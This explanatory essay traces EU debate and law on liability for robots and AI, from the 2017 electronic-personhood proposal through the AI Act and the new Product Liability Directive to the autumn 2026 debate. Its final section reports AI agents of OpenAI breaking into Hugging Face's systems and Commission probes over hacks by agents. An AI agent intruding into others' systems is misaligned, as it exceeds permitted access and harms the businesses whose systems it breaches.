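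AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them, each with very little money. To extend the invented example, suppose a company runs 100 warehouse robots and sets aside €200,000 for each, or €20 million in total. If one entity owns all the robots, the whole €20 million is available after a fire, and the neighbour recovers the full loss. If each robot is a separate electronic person, the neighbour can reach only €200,000 of it. Zucca concludes that capital requirements for each entity become ineffective, and that even grouping a few units in each entity preserves most of the protection from liability. If two robots shared €400,000, the precaution would save the owner only about €4,000 per robot, still too little to justify it.

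Under paragraph 59(f) each robot would itself be a person, so every fleet would start out divided into separate legal persons. The resolution was at least about robots with some physical form, which, unlike software agents, nobody can copy for free.

The other danger is a defect shared by many entities that run on the same underlying model. Suppose a faulty update makes all 100 robots start fires in the same week. The damage comes to €100 million, and the victims are €80 million short even if the company has pooled the funds. Pooling works when accidents are independent, because the funds for the many robots that cause no damage that year help pay for the damage caused by the few that do. A shared defect makes the accidents happen together, which could also overwhelm an insurer.

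The owners of the robots cannot repair the model. According to Zucca, the developer's incentives therefore become decisive, but under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm that the model's defects cause. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that passes on all the risk has little reason to check its borrowers, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. In his comparison, the developer is the lender, and the victims hold the claims that rank first for payment. Unlike investors, the victims cannot judge the price of those claims.

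Zucca calculates that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its model cannot pay. In the example, that is nearly all of the €80 million, whereas a 5% share would be €4 million. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it should bear the full harm from its defects. Zucca acknowledges that the 5% rule has a different purpose, and uses it to show how far existing practice is from what he recommends.

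He also warns against borrowing solvency rules from insurance, which require enough capital to survive a year with a probability of 99.5%. A shared failure with a 0.4% chance of happening in a given year can fall outside that standard, so a developer could greatly improve safety by cutting the chance to 0.1% and still have to hold the same amount of capital.

### Does personhood add anything to insurance?

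Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities can still work if the law adds together the liabilities of entities under common control, makes developers liable for defects in their models and requires them to hold capital to pay. Regulators would also have to judge capital rules by both solvency and the incentives they create. The earlier example suggests that, to compensate accident victims, the fund or insurance behind each robot must also be large enough to cover the damage the robot is likely to do.

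Those conditions would make electronic persons much safer for victims because companies would have to pay. The robot would still be useful as a name on a register and a place to send claims. Nevejans similarly wrote in 2016 that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would be "far more effective at compensating victims". She did not test this with figures, and the example shows that insurance can leave incentives weak. Personhood would not strengthen them, and making a robot the legal owner of a fund would not help if the fund were too small.

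Giving victims a clear defendant doesn't require personhood either. Nevejans proposed that the firm renting the robot to several shops should be liable unless the evidence pointed to someone else. EU law already gives people hurt in road accidents a direct claim against the vehicle's insurer, although the car is not a legal person. Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for each. Victims would then have the single defendant he had looked for in 2020, and it would be an existing person or company.

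Bertolini's earlier argument is most persuasive for a product with many contributors and no obvious operator. Even then, the law could require the contributors to name one of themselves as the liable party and insure that company before they put the product on the market.

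## What the EU did instead, 2017 to December 2026

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. Instead, it looked for ways to hold the people and companies involved with a robot liable, and by 2020 the Parliament had adopted the same approach. The resulting laws make it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers, but some people harmed by robots may still find that nobody has to compensate them.

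### The Commission's reply and its 2018 strategy

According to The Parliament Magazine, Moedas told MEPs in the plenary debate of February 2017 that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots. The Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the 1985 product liability directive with new technologies in mind. He wanted to gather data and experience from tests before designing a legal framework.

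The Commission's formal reply, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, followed in May. National Law Review describes initiatives on product liability and safety, on certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and on research funding. None of them required a new legal status for robots.

The European Commission's AI strategy of 25 April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, contains nothing about electronic persons. A single sentence covers both the Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" and the EESC's opinion. The Commission accepted part of the Parliament's premise on liability, writing that advanced robots might act in ways that nobody had envisaged when they first went into operation. It responded cautiously, promising guidance on interpreting the 1985 directive and a report on possible gaps in liability law, both by mid-2019, and an expert group to help with the analysis.

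The strategy, which left out electronic persons, appeared two weeks after the press reported the open letter. If an early draft included the status, as Nevejans had feared, the letter may have helped to remove it. But the published text is equally consistent with the Commission never having intended to propose the status, and Moedas's remarks 14 months earlier support that explanation.

The Commission had also heard similar advice from the EESC, which had opposed the status since May 2017, and from its own ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. In a footnote to the strategy, the Commission cited the group's statement of 9 March 2018, in which the group denied that machines could have the moral standing of human beings. The letter gave the opposition publicity, but nothing in the strategy shows that it changed the Commission's mind.

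### Two expert groups reject the status

The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to advise it on the strategy. In June 2019 the group published its policy and investment recommendations, 33 by the Commission's count. In them, it urged policymakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots. It considered the idea fundamentally inconsistent with human agency, accountability and responsibility, and thought it would create a significant moral hazard.

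The group did not argue the point at length, and its verdict was not independent of the earlier campaign. Its members included Raja Chatila, who had signed the open letter, and Catelijne Muller, who had drafted the EESC's opinion and whom *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists as a founder of ALLAI. If the letter did influence EU policy, it more plausibly did so through this group than through the strategy.

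The other group, the New Technologies formation, made a fuller case. It was the half of the Commission's expert group on liability that looked beyond product liability law. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, published in November 2019, it concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. The experts reasoned that even when a machine is fully autonomous, the harm it causes generally comes from a risk that an existing person or company is responsible for. Where it does not, they preferred to place new duties on existing people and companies rather than create a new kind of legal person.

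These experts warned that a fund for each electronic person would cap liability. They argued that if a driverless car instead had enough assets to pay victims as much as they would receive under existing liability and insurance rules, making the car a person would be a formality.

This argument is better than the open letter's argument about robots' limited abilities, because it applies however capable the car becomes. It is also narrower, since the experts took no position on company law, including whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

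The experts also thought existing law was inadequate. They recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could cause significant harm in public places, and defined the operator as the person with the most control over the risk. Producers would remain liable for defects that appeared after sale if they still controlled the updates. If a machine had failed to keep a log it should have kept, the victim's case would be easier to prove. The experts also supported compulsory insurance for some risks and compensation funds for people harmed by uninsured or unidentified machines. These recommendations included much of what the Parliament had wanted in 2017, but not electronic personhood.

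### The Parliament changes its position

On 20 October 2020 the Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI. The resolution on civil liability, 2020/2014(INL), whose rapporteur was the German EPP member Axel Voss, passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In paragraph 7 the Parliament declared that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It said that the harm they do is nearly always the result of "someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". It added that tracing a particular harm to a particular human decision might be impossible, but that the law could avoid this difficulty by making those who create, maintain or control the risk liable.

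Within four years, the Parliament had abandoned an option that it had asked the Commission to study "in the long run". Its objection that legal personality was "not necessary" is milder than the High-Level Expert Group's, since it leaves open whether personality would be wrong in principle. In a separate resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day, however, the Parliament called legal personality for AI inappropriate because it feared the effect on human creators' incentives.

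The Parliament annexed a complete draft regulation to the liability resolution. In 2017 it had asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and the risk management approach. The new draft applied strict liability to operators of AI systems on a list of high-risk types. Operators of all other systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault. "Operator" meant the business that used a system and benefited from it, as well as any business that controlled the system by supplying data and continuing support.

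The draft required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance and capped their strict liability at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. People hurt in the same incident would share the capped amount.

The cap on injury claims is surprising because paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution had opposed limiting how much victims could recover. A victim could still bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, but would have to prove a defect. The Parliament had also become less supportive of compensation funds. It now opposed a publicly funded EU scheme and saw a role for national funds only in exceptional cases.

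### What became law

The Commission proposed a safety law and two liability directives instead of adopting the Parliament's draft. Only one of the directives became law.

The safety law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its main duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. Both must be people, companies, public authorities or other bodies, so an AI system cannot owe a duty under the Act. The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, and design it to record logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs. A breach can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages.

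The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim showed that the company had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The proposal left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years later.

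In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, did become law, replacing the 1985 directive. It treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet, so a company that develops AI software can be liable as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that the victim does not use purely for work. Only human beings can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses, such as money lost through a trading program.

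Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after that date. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, even if it learns dangerous behaviour in 2028, unless somebody substantially modifies it.

If a country misses the deadline, victims there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, because the Court of Justice has held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on one. National judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, a victim might have to seek compensation from the state for transposing the directive late.

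### A self-learning robot injures a passer-by

Suppose a manufacturer puts a delivery robot on the market in 2027 and a shop buys one. The robot keeps learning as it works. After some months it starts taking a blind corner at full speed, because this has saved time before. It knocks down a passer-by and breaks her leg.

In a country that has transposed the directive, she can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the fault lies in steering software from another company, she can sue either company for her whole loss. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer.

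The manufacturer may argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. In 2017 the Parliament expected this defence to defeat such claims, but it will now seldom work. A court judging whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later, if the defect came from software or updates under its control. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

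The passer-by must still prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs and test results. The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if she shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

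Her case is weakest if a well-designed robot might have hit her too, for example because she stepped out from behind a van. She would have to show that this robot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the directive does not specify whether to compare it with a careful human courier or with other robots. The logs may record how fast it was going but not why it had learned to go so fast. She will probably need an expert even to show that a defect is likely.

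The manufacturer has another defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances, so the result may depend on where the accident happens.

The directive does not make the shop liable merely for using the robot. To claim against the shop, she must rely on national law, which usually requires fault, although Italy, for example, has strict liability for damage by things in a person's custody. Under the Parliament's 2020 draft, she could have claimed up to the cap from the shop without proving a defect, if the robot was on the high-risk list. Now she may recover nothing if she cannot show that a defect is likely or that the shop was careless. A liability gap remains, though it is much smaller than the Parliament feared in 2017.

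### What became of the 2017 requests

The Parliament had wanted a new EU agency to run its register of advanced robots (Mańko, 2017, *New laws needed for robots*). The EU now has a register and a supervisory office, but neither is meant to compensate victims.

| 2017 request or option | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Dropped. The Parliament itself called legal personality unnecessary in 2020. |
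| Compulsory insurance | Dropped for robots in general. EU motor insurance rules cover driverless cars but not machines with a top speed of 14 km/h or less, such as robots that move at walking pace. |
| Compensation fund | Left to member states. The new directive allows them to use or create schemes for victims who cannot recover because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. |
| Limited liability | Rejected for defective products. Neither a contract nor national law may limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the new directive. |
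| Register | Changed. The AI Act provides for an EU database of certain high-risk AI systems, but an entry does not lead to a fund. |
| Agency | Changed. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and supervises general-purpose AI models. |

The lack of an insurance requirement matters most to the passer-by, because even if she wins, she may collect little from a small, uninsured manufacturer.

### The liability debate of autumn 2026

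In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident revived the argument about liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, names Voss among the MEPs who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

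The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the question in a plenary debate on 22 October. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and wanted it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes in a house, nobody calls it innovative and the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right who had led the Parliament's work on a package that delayed a core part of the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

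The break-in at Hugging Face is a better argument for a new act than Van Sparrentak's comparison, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats commercial AI software much like a phone charger. But companies cannot claim under the directive, and manufacturers are not liable under it for products they have neither marketed nor put into service. A business harmed by an AI agent during a developer's internal tests must therefore rely mainly on national rules about fault. Kokalari's answer does not help that business either, because fines under the AI Act do not compensate those harmed.

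Reviving the withdrawn directive would only partly solve the problem. The directive might have made the developer's fault easier to link to the damage, but the business would still have had to prove that fault. Strict liability for testing would go further and bring back what Delvaux wanted "as a rule" in 2016.

The Commission has so far relied on enforcement. Stanciuc reports that by late October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.
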